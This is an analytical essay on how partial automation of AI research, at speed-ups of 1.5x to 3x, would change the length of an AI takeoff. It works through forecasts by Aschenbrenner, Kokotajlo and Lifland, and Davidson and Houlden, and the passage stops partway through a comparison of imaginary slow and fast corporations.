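# Softer or sharper AI takeoff: what a phase of 1.5x to 3x faster research would change

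## What a phased takeoff is, and where the figures 1.5x to 3x come from

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating parts of AI research to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A takeoff is sharp if it takes about a year or less, and softer if it takes several years. A phased takeoff has a middle period of partial automation, in which AI does much of the work of AI research but humans still do tasks that the rest depends on. Research speeds up modestly during this period and much more after it.

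The figures 1.5x to 3x for that stretch come from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team who released the book-length *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter 2024, in Lawfare). He launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI) alongside it, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, so he has a financial interest in the subject. He mainly forecast a sharp takeoff, and the lower figures come from a variant he sketched in case full automation was slow to arrive.

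### AI research as a loop

AI can do most of the work in a research project and still speed the project up only two- or threefold, because the parts of the work depend on one another. In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner describes an AI researcher's job as a cycle of reading the literature and coming up with an idea, writing the code for an experiment, running it, and interpreting the result.

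*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sorts the same activities into selecting experiments and implementing them. In its rough sketch of a typical month at a leading company, most of the computing power goes into one big training run. Teams share the rest, the company's experiment compute, and each team does about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to find bugs. Ideas that work at small scale get a larger test, and a few end up in the big run.

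Coding is the easiest part of this loop for AI to take over, because examples of code are plentiful and checking whether a program works is easier than judging whether an experiment was worth doing. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI that makes coding about 100 times faster. They estimate that research as a whole would then go only about 5 times faster, since people would still have to wait for experiments to finish, argue over the results and decide what to try next. Skill at those decisions is called research taste.

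Aschenbrenner similarly argues that if AI automates 70% of a job, the remaining 30% soon becomes the bottleneck. If 70% of the working time fell to zero and the rest took as long as before, the job would go about 3.3 times faster (1/0.3), however good the AI was at its share. By the same arithmetic, a 1.5x speed-up would mean removing a third of the time, and a 3x speed-up two thirds. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that this is not a hard limit, because an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of progress even if implementation still took up half of the researchers' time. The calculation therefore describes AI that takes over people's tasks, and it fits less well once AI improves the choice of tasks.

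### Software, compute and unhobbling

Faster research is also only part of what makes AI better. Aschenbrenner splits past progress into growth in computing power, gains in algorithmic efficiency and a looser category he calls unhobbling (*I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, in Situational Awareness). He estimated that training compute grew by about half an order of magnitude a year, or slightly more than 3x. Algorithmic efficiency grew at about the same rate, so each year a developer could reach a given level of performance with about a third of the computing power needed the year before. Together, the two trends increased what he calls effective compute about tenfold a year.

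AI that does AI research mainly affects the software side. A company can use a better algorithm almost at once, as Kokotajlo and Lifland point out, but a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production.

Unhobbling means removing a limitation that keeps a model from using abilities it already has. Developers can do this by prompting a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers, giving it tools such as a web browser, or training it further after the initial pretraining. The gains can be large. Aschenbrenner cites results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on tasks that require a model to act on its own. The base model of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of them, the version OpenAI released on 20%, and versions with later training, tools and supporting software on nearly 40%. He concedes that it is hard to measure these gains on the same scale as the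 others. Unhobbling matters here because he expected either more of it or one more generation of models to take AI from partial to full automation of research.

### Aschenbrenner's schedule

In the main forecast, AGI arrives in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028, because millions of automated researchers compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. By AGI he meant AI that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, but he allowed that the last part of that job might be hard to automate. He expected AI abilities to be uneven, so a system might code better than the best engineers and still have blind spots elsewhere that humans would have to cover. He wrote that this "might soften takeoff some" and described what the softer version could look like.

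| Years | State of automation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | A "proto-automated-engineer" with blind spots in other areas | "Speeds up work by 1.5x-2x"; progress gradually begins to accelerate |
| 2027/28 | "Proto-automated-researchers" that can automate more than 90%; some human bottlenecks remain, along with trouble in coordinating so many AI workers | Speeds up progress by 3x or more |
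| 2028/29 | Full automation | Progress at 10x or more, leading to superintelligence |

He did not expect the middle phase to last "more than a few years". Elsewhere in the same chapter he dates the stages a little differently. In that version, the proto-automated researcher appears with the models of 2026/27, and unhobbling, a somewhat better model and faster inference take another year or two. The tenfold acceleration comes by 2028, and superintelligence follows by the end of the decade. These dates are evidently rough, and the first period he gave has begun, so we can start checking them against events.

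The speed-ups are rough too. Aschenbrenner argues at some length for the 10x, including against the objection that compute for experiments would run short. He gives no comparable argument for the 1.5x, 2x and 3x, which are an informed guess by someone who had worked at a leading laboratory.

The figures also don't form a single range, because 1.5x to 2x applies to "work" and 3x applies to "progress". An engineer who finishes twice as many tasks does not double the rate at which models improve. If "work" means engineering work, the step from 2x to 3x is larger than it looks, since the earlier stage may speed up progress only slightly.

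The sharp and phased versions also start from different points. The sharp version runs from AGI in 2027 to superintelligence in 2028. The phased version starts with a proto-automated engineer, perhaps a year before the main forecast's AGI, and reaches superintelligence in 2028/29, perhaps a year later than the main forecast or perhaps hardly later at all. Some of the extra length therefore comes from counting an early stage that the sharp version leaves out. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median of about one year to superintelligence starts from a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human, but faster and in many copies. They think such a system would speed up research fivefold, so their year begins after the 1.5x to 3x phase has ended.

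### Four quantities that look alike

Claims that AI makes research "twice as fast" can refer to at least four different things.

The narrowest measure is the coding speed-up, which is how much less time a programming task takes with AI than without it. A company can test this in a trial with programmers. Coding can speed up far more than research does, as in the estimate that 100x faster coding yields 5x faster research.

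The 1.5x to 3x range is best read as describing the research multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would at the same moment without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this the "AI R&D progress multiplier" and define it by comparing two similar projects, only one of which may use AI to speed up its algorithmic work. Neither may scale up its compute significantly. If the project without AI help needs five weeks to make the progress that the other makes in one, the multiplier is 5. No company runs the project without AI help, so nobody observes the multiplier directly, and estimates rely on surveys, experiments on parts of the work, and models. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, now calls the same quantity "uplift" in its *AI Futures Model* (2025).

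Observed acceleration is the present pace of AI progress divided by its pace in an earlier period, whatever the cause. Benchmarks can show it, but it can be higher or lower than the multiplier. METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time skilled humans need for them, and this length has grown faster since 2024 than before. That could mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In his comments on that model, Kokotajlo thought it more likely that companies had started in 2024 to spend far more computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. He expected the effect to fade once such training made up most of the total. In that case, observed acceleration would be well above 1 even though AI contributed little to the research. Conversely, if ideas become harder to find, or companies stop adding compute and staff,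 AI could double the speed of research compared with what humans alone would manage while the trend on a benchmark stays straight.

Finally, overall progress includes growth in compute, which a research multiplier does not affect in the short run. At Aschenbrenner's rates, software and compute each contribute half an order of magnitude a year, or one order in total. A research multiplier of 2 raises the software contribution to one order, so the total rises to 1.5 orders a year and AI improves 1.5 times as fast. With a multiplier of 3, AI improves twice as fast, and with a multiplier of 10, 5.5 times as fast. This calculation leaves out unhobbling and assumes that software gains do not become harder to find, so it is only a guide to the proportions. It does suggest that the middle phase would look milder from outside than a figure of 3x implies.

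### The older dispute over fast and slow takeoff

People were arguing about how long takeoff would last before today's language models existed, and the vocabulary has changed since. According to AI Impacts' summary of his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. On that scale, even the softer version of Aschenbrenner's schedule is moderate.

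The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used "slow" differently. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he meant that AI would have large, visible effects before it became extremely powerful. Specifically, world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a transformative AI would be easier to build and would already transform a great deal. Slow in this sense is still very fast by ordinary standards. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In the model discussed there, by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI goes from 20% to 100% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, in about three years.

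Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagreed. In the exchange published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he granted that every powerful system has precursors but denied that the precursors must have much effect. He pointed out that the nuclear pile in Chicago was almost critical an hour before it was critical, and that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of the impact. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make each system as useful as they can. Yudkowsky answered that this is a reason why AI might develop differently, but does not establish that it will develop smoothly.

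A phased takeoff is closer to Christiano's picture, since a proto-automated engineer is already useful, though worse than a fully automated one. It matches only partly, because Christiano's test concerns the world economy and the phase Aschenbrenner describes takes place inside a few companies. Research there could run at three times its former speed for two years with little effect on world output. Yudkowsky would then be right about what most people see, even though the development had been gradual.

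### Why the length matters, and three views of it

The longer the middle phase lasts, the more time people have to notice that AI is speeding up its own development and to respond while humans still do an essential part of the work. If a government needs a year to agree on a safeguard and put it into effect, it could do so two or three times in a three-year phase, with a chance to correct its mistakes, but at most once in a sharp takeoff.

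Forecasters disagree about how long AI research will stay in the 1.5x to 3x range. Some expect it to pass through in months, as better AI quickly removes the remaining human bottlenecks. Others expect it to stay there for a few years, as in Aschenbrenner's softer schedule. This is also quite possible under the AI Futures Project's later forecasts. Lifland gives a 30% chance that superintelligence follows within a year of an automated coder (AI that can replace all the human coders of a leading AI project) and a 60% chance that it follows within three years. A third group thinks acceleration will stay roughly in this range, because experiment compute and data limit what any amount of extra research labour can achieve.

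## How faster research translates into calendar time

Research spends most of a takeoff at its slower speeds, even if most of the progress comes at the faster ones. To see why, count the progress that remains in human-pace years. One human-pace year is the progress that human researchers without AI help would make in one year. A stage that needs *h* human-pace years lasts *h*/*m* calendar years if the research multiplier is *m* throughout, and the length of the whole transition is the sum over its stages:

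$$T = \frac{h_1}{m_1} + \frac{h_2}{m_2} + \frac{h_3}{m_3} + \dots$$

In practice the multiplier would rise gradually rather than in steps, but the same rule applies however short the stages are.

Both ingredients are hard to estimate. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) point out that Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast depends heavily on the first, a guess at how long humans would take to develop superhuman AI without AI assistance. By Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion, the forecast implies that ten years of progress at recent rates would happen in 13 months, about nine times the recent pace.

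### A transition of twelve human-pace years

Suppose, for illustration, that getting from the first AI that noticeably speeds up research to superintelligence requires software progress that would take 12 years at the human pace. If research runs at 10x throughout, the transition takes 1.2 years. Now suppose that the first three years' worth of progress happens at 1.75x, the middle of Aschenbrenner's opening range, the next three at 3x and the last six at 10x. These stages take 1.7, 1.0 and 0.6 calendar years, or about 3.3 in all. The two slower stages cover half of the progress but take about 82% of the time.

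| Human-pace years at 1.75x | At 3x | At 10x | Total calendar years | Share of time below 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 1.2 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.9 | 48% |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.6 | 69% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.3 | 82% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 90% |

Each human-pace year of research done at 1.75x instead of 10x adds almost six months to the transition, and each one done at 3x instead of 10x adds about three. Changes at the fast end matter much less. Running the last stage at 100x instead of 10x would only cut the total from 3.3 years to 2.8. Lowering the first stage from 1.75x to 1.5x would add 0.3 years, half the length of the last stage at 10x. Averaging the multipliers is a mistake for the same reason. Their average weighted by progress is 6.2x, which would imply a transition of 1.9 years, but the 12 human-pace years of research actually take 3.3 years, a pace of 3.6x.

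Aschenbrenner gave dates and speeds, so we can multiply the two to find how much research his softer schedule covers. If each of his three stages lasts a year, at 1.75x, 3x and 10x, together they cover nearly 15 years of research at the human pace. The first two stages take two-thirds of the calendar time but produce about a third of the progress. A forecast that the middle phase will last three years at 2x therefore implies that getting from partial to full automation is hard enough to take six years at the human pace.

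The example covers only software progress. If the 12 years also included the normal growth in compute, the three multipliers would shrink again, to about 1.4x, 2x and 5.5x on overall progress. The phased transition would then last about 4.8 years, and the full-speed transition about 2.2 years.

Some delays do not shrink with the multiplier. Aschenbrenner notes in *From AGI to Superintelligence* that a big training run takes months. Two three-month runs that halted all other work would lengthen the 1.2-year transition by 42% but the 3.3-year one by only 15%. He expects developers to get around this by doing fewer big runs or using some of their efficiency gains to finish runs in days. Davidson and Houlden simulated the second option, with training time halving whenever the pace of software progress doubled. The chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year barely changed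 (57% against 56%), so retraining probably does not rule out a sharp takeoff, though it makes the shortest ones less plausible.

### The choice of comparison

A middle phase of modest speed-ups shortens takeoff compared with no AI help or late AI help, but lengthens it compared with a jump to 10x at the very start. With the middle phase, the 12 human-pace years of research leading to superintelligence take 3.3 years. Without any AI help, they would take 12. If AI gave no help until it could do the whole job, and research then went at 10x, the first six would take six years and the last six 0.6, for a total of 6.6. If research went at 10x from the start, all 12 would take 1.2 years.

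The two cases in that last comparison differ in AI's starting ability as well as in research speed. For research to go at 10x from the start, AI must already be able to do the work that, in the phased version, it learns to do over six years' worth of research at the human pace. The takeoff is softer in the phased version because full automation turns out to be further away than the sharp forecast supposed, and the partial speed-ups make up some of that distance.

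Research speedups before full automation also bring forward the date of full automation. In the example, it arrives after 2.7 years instead of the six years unassisted humans would have needed. Measuring only from full automation onward would miss this difference, because the remaining stage lasts 0.6 years either way.

When the AI Futures Project replaced its timelines model in December 2025, its forecast date for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later, in significant part because it now expected smaller speed-ups before that milestone. With median parameters, the old model gave 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave 2032. Changes in the modelling accounted for more of the shift than new evidence about AI did. Lower multipliers in the middle phase therefore lengthen the forecast transition and delay the start of its fastest part.

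### Why a constant multiplier gives a bounded lead

Each human-pace year of progress takes more work than the last, although they have been counted as equal so far. Human researchers have kept up their pace only by becoming more numerous and using more compute. If research effort has to double every year to keep progress steady, the twelfth year takes about 2,000 times as much effort as the first. If a project gets through all 12 years of progress in little more than one calendar year, the number of researchers and their compute have too little time to grow that much, so AI has to supply nearly all of the increase.

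Davidson and Houlden describe this with a standard model from the economics of growth. In a slightly simplified form, it is

$$S^b \propto \int E^a \, dt$$

where *S* is the efficiency of AI software, *E* is research effort at a given moment, and the integral adds up the contributions over time. The exponent *a* is below 1 if researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent *b* reflects how quickly improvements get harder to find. The larger it is, the more accumulated effort each doubling of *S* requires.

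Suppose that effort doubles every *D* years, so that *E* grows as $2^{t/D}$. Then $E^a$ grows as $2^{at/D}$, and once this has gone on for a while its integral grows at the same rate. Taking the *b*-th root gives

$$S \propto 2^{(a/b)\,t/D}$$

Each doubling of effort therefore produces *a*/*b* doublings of software efficiency. This ratio is the returns parameter, *r*. Under steady growth, cumulative effort also doubles every *D* years, so *r* is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. The Forethought paper *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate* expresses this in growth rates. If inputs grow at *g*% a year, outputs grow at *r* times *g*%. For example, if software became 100 times as efficient while research effort grew tenfold, *r* would be 2.

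Now let AI multiply effort by a constant *m* from some date onwards. From then on, each year adds $m^a$ times as much to the integral as it would have done without AI. Eventually the work done since that date dwarfs everything before it, and the whole integral is $m^a$ times as large. Unassisted researchers would reach the same total *L* years later, when $2^{aL/D} = m^a$. The exponent *a* cancels, and what remains is

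$$L = D \log_2 m$$

With *m* = 3 and effort that doubles yearly, the lead levels off at about 1.6 years. If *a* is 1, the project makes two years' worth of progress in its first year with AI, 1.3 in the second and 1.1 in the third, and then is close to its old pace again. A tenfold boost gives a lead of 3.3 years. To keep the pace tripled, the multiplier on effort would have to quadruple every year.

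In this formula, *m* multiplies effort, whereas the research multiplier of 1.5x to 3x multiplies the rate of progress. If *a* is below 1, tripling the rate requires more than tripling the effort, and the lead is then larger by a factor of 1/*a*. Under Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, *a* is 0.3 for research labour with a fixed stock of compute, so doubling the labour overnight would raise the pace by only 23%. With that value, a research multiplier held at 3 would lead to a final advantage of about 5.3 years, but the advantage would build up slowly. The first three years would bring 2.5, 2.0 and 1.7 years' worth of progress. The simple calendar-time rule therefore overstates progress somewhat over two or three years and badly over ten.

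Economists distinguish a "level effect", a one-time gain after which growth returns to its old rate, from a "growth effect", which lasts. Aschenbrenner uses the distinction to argue that a bounded lead could be enough to reach superintelligence. He imagines a country that raises its spending on science from 1% to 20% of GDP. Its growth rate eventually falls back, but only after decades of much faster growth. He expected automation to increase research effort about a millionfold, which is 20 doublings. If effort normally doubled every year, the formula above would give a lead of about 20 years, which by most guesses is more than enough. The millionfold figure is the weak point, because experiment compute does not grow with the number of AI researchers, and Aschenbrenner himself expected their work to speed up progress by about 10x.

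For the acceleration to last, the multiplier has to keep rising, which could happen if better software made the AI researchers more productive. If effort is proportional to *S*, the growth rate of *S* is proportional to $S^{a-b}$. This rate rises as software improves if *a* is larger than *b*, which is the same as *r* being above 1. The Forethought paper illustrates the condition with human population. For a long time, people developed new farming methods, and those methods allowed the population to grow. The doubling from about 200 million people took 1,100 years, the next took 660, and the one from 3.2 billion took 40.

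An *r* above 1 does not by itself make progress explosive. At Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2, software would have to double 20 times before the pace of progress doubled, even if *r* stayed constant. At 2.5, it would have to double five or six times. Over a transition of a few years, the size of the initial speed-up can therefore matter as much as whether *r* is above or below 1.

Automation can also bring a lasting speed-up without self-sustaining acceleration, provided compute keeps growing. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* gives two reasons. A growing stock of chips lets a company run more and better AI researchers every year, so research effort can grow faster than human staff ever did. Better software also makes those researchers more productive. If *r* for cognitive labour alone is below 1, this feedback multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − *r*), or 2 when *r* is 0.5. Davidson's quick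 best guess is that full automation would make software improve 3.3 times as fast and AI as a whole 2.1 times as fast. Even then, overall progress would be no faster than many people expect in the middle phase.

### Gains that earlier AI has already taken

A middle phase also leaves less for full automation to add. Suppose AI triples research effort for several years and then raises it to 30 times the human level. By the formula for the lead, the first step eventually adds 1.6 effort-doubling times and the second adds another 3.3. If AI had gone from no help to 30x in one step, the total would still be 4.9, but all of it would have come after full automation, whereas here a third comes from the middle phase. Anyone who estimates the burst from full automation by assuming no earlier AI help, and then adds a middle phase before it, counts that third twice.

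Something similar may already happen on a small scale. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares AI agents trying to improve an algorithm to pickers who take whatever fruit they can easily reach. They find many improvements to an algorithm that only humans have worked on. If agents have already worked on it, adding more agent labour helps much less, so one agent may match one human while two agents fall short of two humans. From what it calls a very loose reading of the evidence, the essay estimates that agents in March 2026 could match about a month of professional effort on optimisation problems before they needed a stronger model or better supporting software. What is easy to reach depends on the picker, so a better generation of AI will find some fruit that the last one could not reach, and earlier picking will probably remove only part of its gains.

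Davidson and Houlden accept that their main simulation overstates the later burst because it doesn't fully account for the progress that weaker AI would make first. The simulation assumes that AI able to replace every human researcher arrives at once and speeds up software progress by a factor between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. They note that if such a system is good enough for 30x, its predecessors may already have reached 10x. In that case, software would be closer to its limits and *r* would be lower when the system arrived. They partly allowed for this by choosing a median of 8, although several of their methods pointed to 10x or more, and by reducing *r* for the progress they expected before 2030.

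Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks a further correction is needed because full automation would be a large acceleration compared with human researchers alone, but a much smaller one compared with the AI of half a year earlier. He therefore lowered the initial speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's model to represent only the gain over the AI that existed eight months before full automation. With his own guesses for the other parameters, this gives about 2.5 years of progress in the first year. He calls the adjustment ad hoc, and the choice of eight months is also a judgement. In the version of the example that includes compute, the last six years of human-pace progress take 1.1 years at 5.5x. If the speed-up instead held steady at his 2.5x, they would take 2.4 years, and the whole transition would last about six years instead of 4.8.

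Davidson and Houlden tried to address the problem more directly with a variant called "gradual boost". AI begins by adding 10% to the pace of software progress, and the boost grows over five years until it reaches the speed-up sampled for full automation. With the median speed-up of 8x, the boost takes about a year to climb from 1.5x to 3x. With the highest, 32x, it takes about three months, and with the lowest it never reaches 3x.

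The later burst is stronger in this variant. With the gradual build-up, the chance that at least three years of progress fit into a single year rises from 56% to 59%, and the chance for ten years of progress rises from 17% to 32%. But Davidson and Houlden changed two other assumptions at the same time. They raised the median *r* from 1.2 to 1.7, since the simulation now starts before the early gains are gone, and they moved the limits of software further away, by three years of progress. They suspect that these changes explain the stronger result, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradual build-up.

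The percentages also refer to the fastest year in a simulated run. A run can have several years of modest acceleration followed by a year as dramatic as any in the main simulation. Its length would make it count as a softer takeoff, even though the last year would not seem soft to people living through it. Greenblatt objects that the five years are unrealistically long, so long that the one-time jump from full automation can't be distinguished from the gradual acceleration around it.

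## The case for a sharp takeoff

People who expect a sharp takeoff argue that once AI can do a researcher's whole job, companies will run so many copies of it that research would speed up tenfold or more, even if each extra copy added very little. They expect the speedup to pass through the range from 1.5x to 3x quickly, perhaps within months.

### A decade of progress in a year

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner starts by estimating how many human researchers AI could match. He expects companies to have tens of millions of AI chips by 2027. He assumes that a human thinks at about 100 tokens (fragments of words) a minute, and that running a frontier model will cost about as much per token as it did when he wrote. On these assumptions, the chips could do the work of perhaps 100 million human researchers, day and night, whereas a leading laboratory employed a few hundred. A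 company could instead run one million copies of the model at about 100 times human speed.

The number is so large because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* works this out for GPT-4. If training took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations over four months, the hardware performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Producing one token takes about 10¹² operations, so the same hardware could produce three million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 simultaneous tasks at ten tokens a second each. If each of the next two model generations has ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the one before, the figure rises to tens of millions.

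Aschenbrenner expects this workforce to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year, which would make AI software about 100,000 times as efficient. He compares the gain to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. This time, though, the starting point would be an AI that already matches expert researchers.

A millionfold rise in research effort would make research ten times faster if each tenfold increase in effort made it only 47% faster. Davidson and Houlden's median assumption, that doubling research labour raises the pace by 23%, would give a speed-up of about 63x. But that applies a rule about moderate changes in labour to a millionfold increase, and a shortage of compute could stop the gains long before effort had risen that far.

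Aschenbrenner thinks experiment compute is the most important bottleneck, but he argues that AIs doing research could use it at least ten times as efficiently as people do. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that most projects could use 3x to 10x less compute by avoiding bugs, getting experiments right the first time and running only the most informative ones. Researchers can also test many ideas with little compute. The first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed only eight chips for a few days. Experience saves compute too. An intern at a frontier laboratory told him that a senior researcher could often predict the results of the intern's proposed experiments without running them. An AI trained to predict the results of millions of experiments might do this much better.

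Aschenbrenner credits his friend James Bradbury with the best counterargument he has heard. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute little to frontier progress, which Bradbury attributes to their lack of compute. Aschenbrenner replies that most of them were not working on language models until recently and don't know what the laboratories have learned about training large ones. He adds that Google DeepMind reportedly has far more experiment compute than OpenAI but has not pulled far ahead in algorithms. These replies weaken the comparison with academics, but the one about DeepMind relies on a rumour, and none of them shows that AI could use compute ten times as well.

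Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that small gains are available before AI becomes smarter than human researchers, and that these gains compound. For example, the same researchers would get more done if they thought faster. This is a reply to sceptics who might accept that smarter researchers would need less compute but deny that this helps early on. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the size of these early gains.

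### Four milestones in about a year

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote their takeoff forecast as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a leading company has a superhuman coder by March 2027. They take that date as given and ask how long superintelligence would take from there. They define four milestones:

- A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. The company can run 30 copies for every human researcher on 5% of its compute.
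- A superhuman AI researcher has the same advantages in speed and number, but matches the best human researchers at the whole job.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than that. Its lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the company's median one, on a logarithmic scale.
- Superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

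For each gap, they estimate how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI help or more hardware. They then shorten that time using the research multipliers at the start and end of the gap.

| Milestone | Research multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone (80% interval) | Forecast calendar years to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 0.3 |
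| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

### How 100x in coding becomes 5x in research

The first multiplier matters most here because it is closest to the 1.5x to 3x range. Kokotajlo and Lifland get 100x for coding because a superhuman coder is faster than the best programmer, exists in many copies, and replaces average programmers as well as the best ones. Once coding takes almost no time, most of the remaining benefit comes from using compute better.

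| Effect of very fast coding | Effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| The team with the most important project can use all the compute for a while, because its next experiment is ready as soon as the last one ends | 1.5x to 3x |
| Teams find ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2x to 2x |
| AI catches bugs in advance, watches experiments as they run and stops them once the result is clear | 1.2x to 2x |
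| Each experiment tests more variables or rules out more alternative explanations | 1.1x to 1.5x |
| Copies of the same AI share the same blind spots | 0.8x to 1x |

The first row shows the largest effect. At present, if a team's share of compute rose from 20% to 100%, it might work only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With a superhuman coder, the same increase might make the team about five times as fast.

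Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the five ranges (2.12, 1.55, 1.55, 1.28 and 0.89) gives 5.8. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives the same figure, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10, and they settled on an estimate of 5. If every effect were at the low end of its range, the product would be 1.9, and a superhuman coder would still be in the middle phase.

The same method doesn't work well one milestone later. It gave 417x for a superhuman AI researcher, which they thought was too high, and they acknowledge that this is a reason to lower the 5x as well. They got their 25x mainly from surveys. In one calculation, they began with researchers who think 30 times as fast but have the same total compute, so they have a thirtieth as much for each hour of thought. Informal polls led them to guess that a tenfold cut in compute would slow research to 40% of its pace. They extrapolated this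 to 22% for a thirtyfold cut, although their formula gives 26%. Thirty times 22% is about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best, then roughly halved it for the loss of diversity, which gave 26x.

Their other calculation used a survey of five current or former employees of frontier companies, who imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Respondents estimated that AI as a whole would improve 1.5x to 20x as fast, with an average of about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average, because software accounts for only about half of progress, and multiplied it by 2.5 for quality, which again gives about 25x. At least one respondent therefore thought that 900 times as much research labour would speed up overall progress by only 1.5x, the bottom of the 1.5x to 3x range.

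The step to 250x relies on a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median answer implied that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if all its researchers had the best research taste instead of median taste. Two more steps of that size multiply the pace by about ten. The estimate for the last milestone multiplies it by a further 8, which assumes that taste can improve far beyond the human range.

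### Working out a gap by hand

The forecast does not jump from one multiplier to the next. The multiplier rises exponentially, by the same percentage for each equal step of progress. If a gap takes *h* human-pace years and the multiplier rises from *m*₁ to *m*₂, adding up the time for all the small steps gives

$$T = \frac{h}{\ln(m_2/m_1)}\left(\frac{1}{m_1} - \frac{1}{m_2}\right)$$

Getting from the superhuman to the superintelligent AI researcher would take 19 years at 1x speed (*h* = 19), but the multiplier rises from 25 to 250 along the way. The gap therefore takes 19/ln(10) × (1/25 − 1/250) = 0.30 years, which is the published figure. At a constant 25x, it would take 0.76 years.

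The last gap comes to 0.16 years, which also matches the published figure. The first comes to 0.40 years, slightly more than the published 0.3, partly because the published median includes the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder can already do the whole research job. Together, the three hand-calculated gaps take about ten months. The published median for the whole transition is 13 months, from March 2027 to April 2028, because each gap could be much longer than its median but only a little shorter.

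The forecast of about a year holds up under fairly large changes to the multipliers. If all four were half as large, the three gaps would take 1.7 years instead of 0.86. If only the first multiplier were wrong, and a superhuman coder sped up research by just 2x, the first gap would take 0.73 years instead of 0.40.

The estimate is more sensitive to the human-only times. The 19-year figure assumes that people would need ten years of research to automate the company's median researcher and another five to match the best one. Going from 10 to 15 years of cumulative research is about 0.6 doublings. The next gap needs twice as many doublings, which takes the total from 15 to about 34 years, a difference of 19. If the step from median to best took ten years instead of five, the same method would give 60 human-only years for the next gap. That gap would then last 0.94 years under the formula, instead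 of 0.30.

### How firm the forecast is

The 80% interval for the whole transition runs from June 2027 to after 2100, or from three months to more than 70 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the slow end of the last gap is probably too slow, because they assumed that training compute would not grow. That assumption makes sense for a burst lasting a year but not for a transition lasting decades, and more compute would shorten the slow cases most. But they also treated the multipliers as known, so the interval omits one of the main uncertainties.

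They also asked four professional forecasters from FutureSearch. The group's combined median for the first gap was 0.55 years, with an interval from 0 to 2.1 years, compared with 0.3 years in the main forecast. For the second gap, three of the forecasters gave a median of one year, while the main forecast again gave 0.3. The three thought humans alone would cross that gap in 11.5 years, less than the 19 in the main forecast. Their medians for the second gap imply research at roughly 12 times the human pace, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland's imply more than 60 times. The forecasters evidently expected AI to help much less, but they still expected it to cross the first two gaps in about a year and a half.

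When their new model came out in December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The old forecast is best understood as a careful statement of what two well-informed people found plausible. Its arithmetic holds up, but several of its most important inputs are guesses supported by very small surveys.

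### Slow and fast corporations

Asking what would happen if researchers became slower is one way to estimate the speed-up from full automation without listing its causes. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary companies, each with total compute equal to 10 million years of work by an H100, a widely used AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
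|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier company | Similar to current frontier companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who work 50 times as fast as people. They get 50 years of thinking time in one calendar year, but the company's compute for that year has to be spread across all 50.

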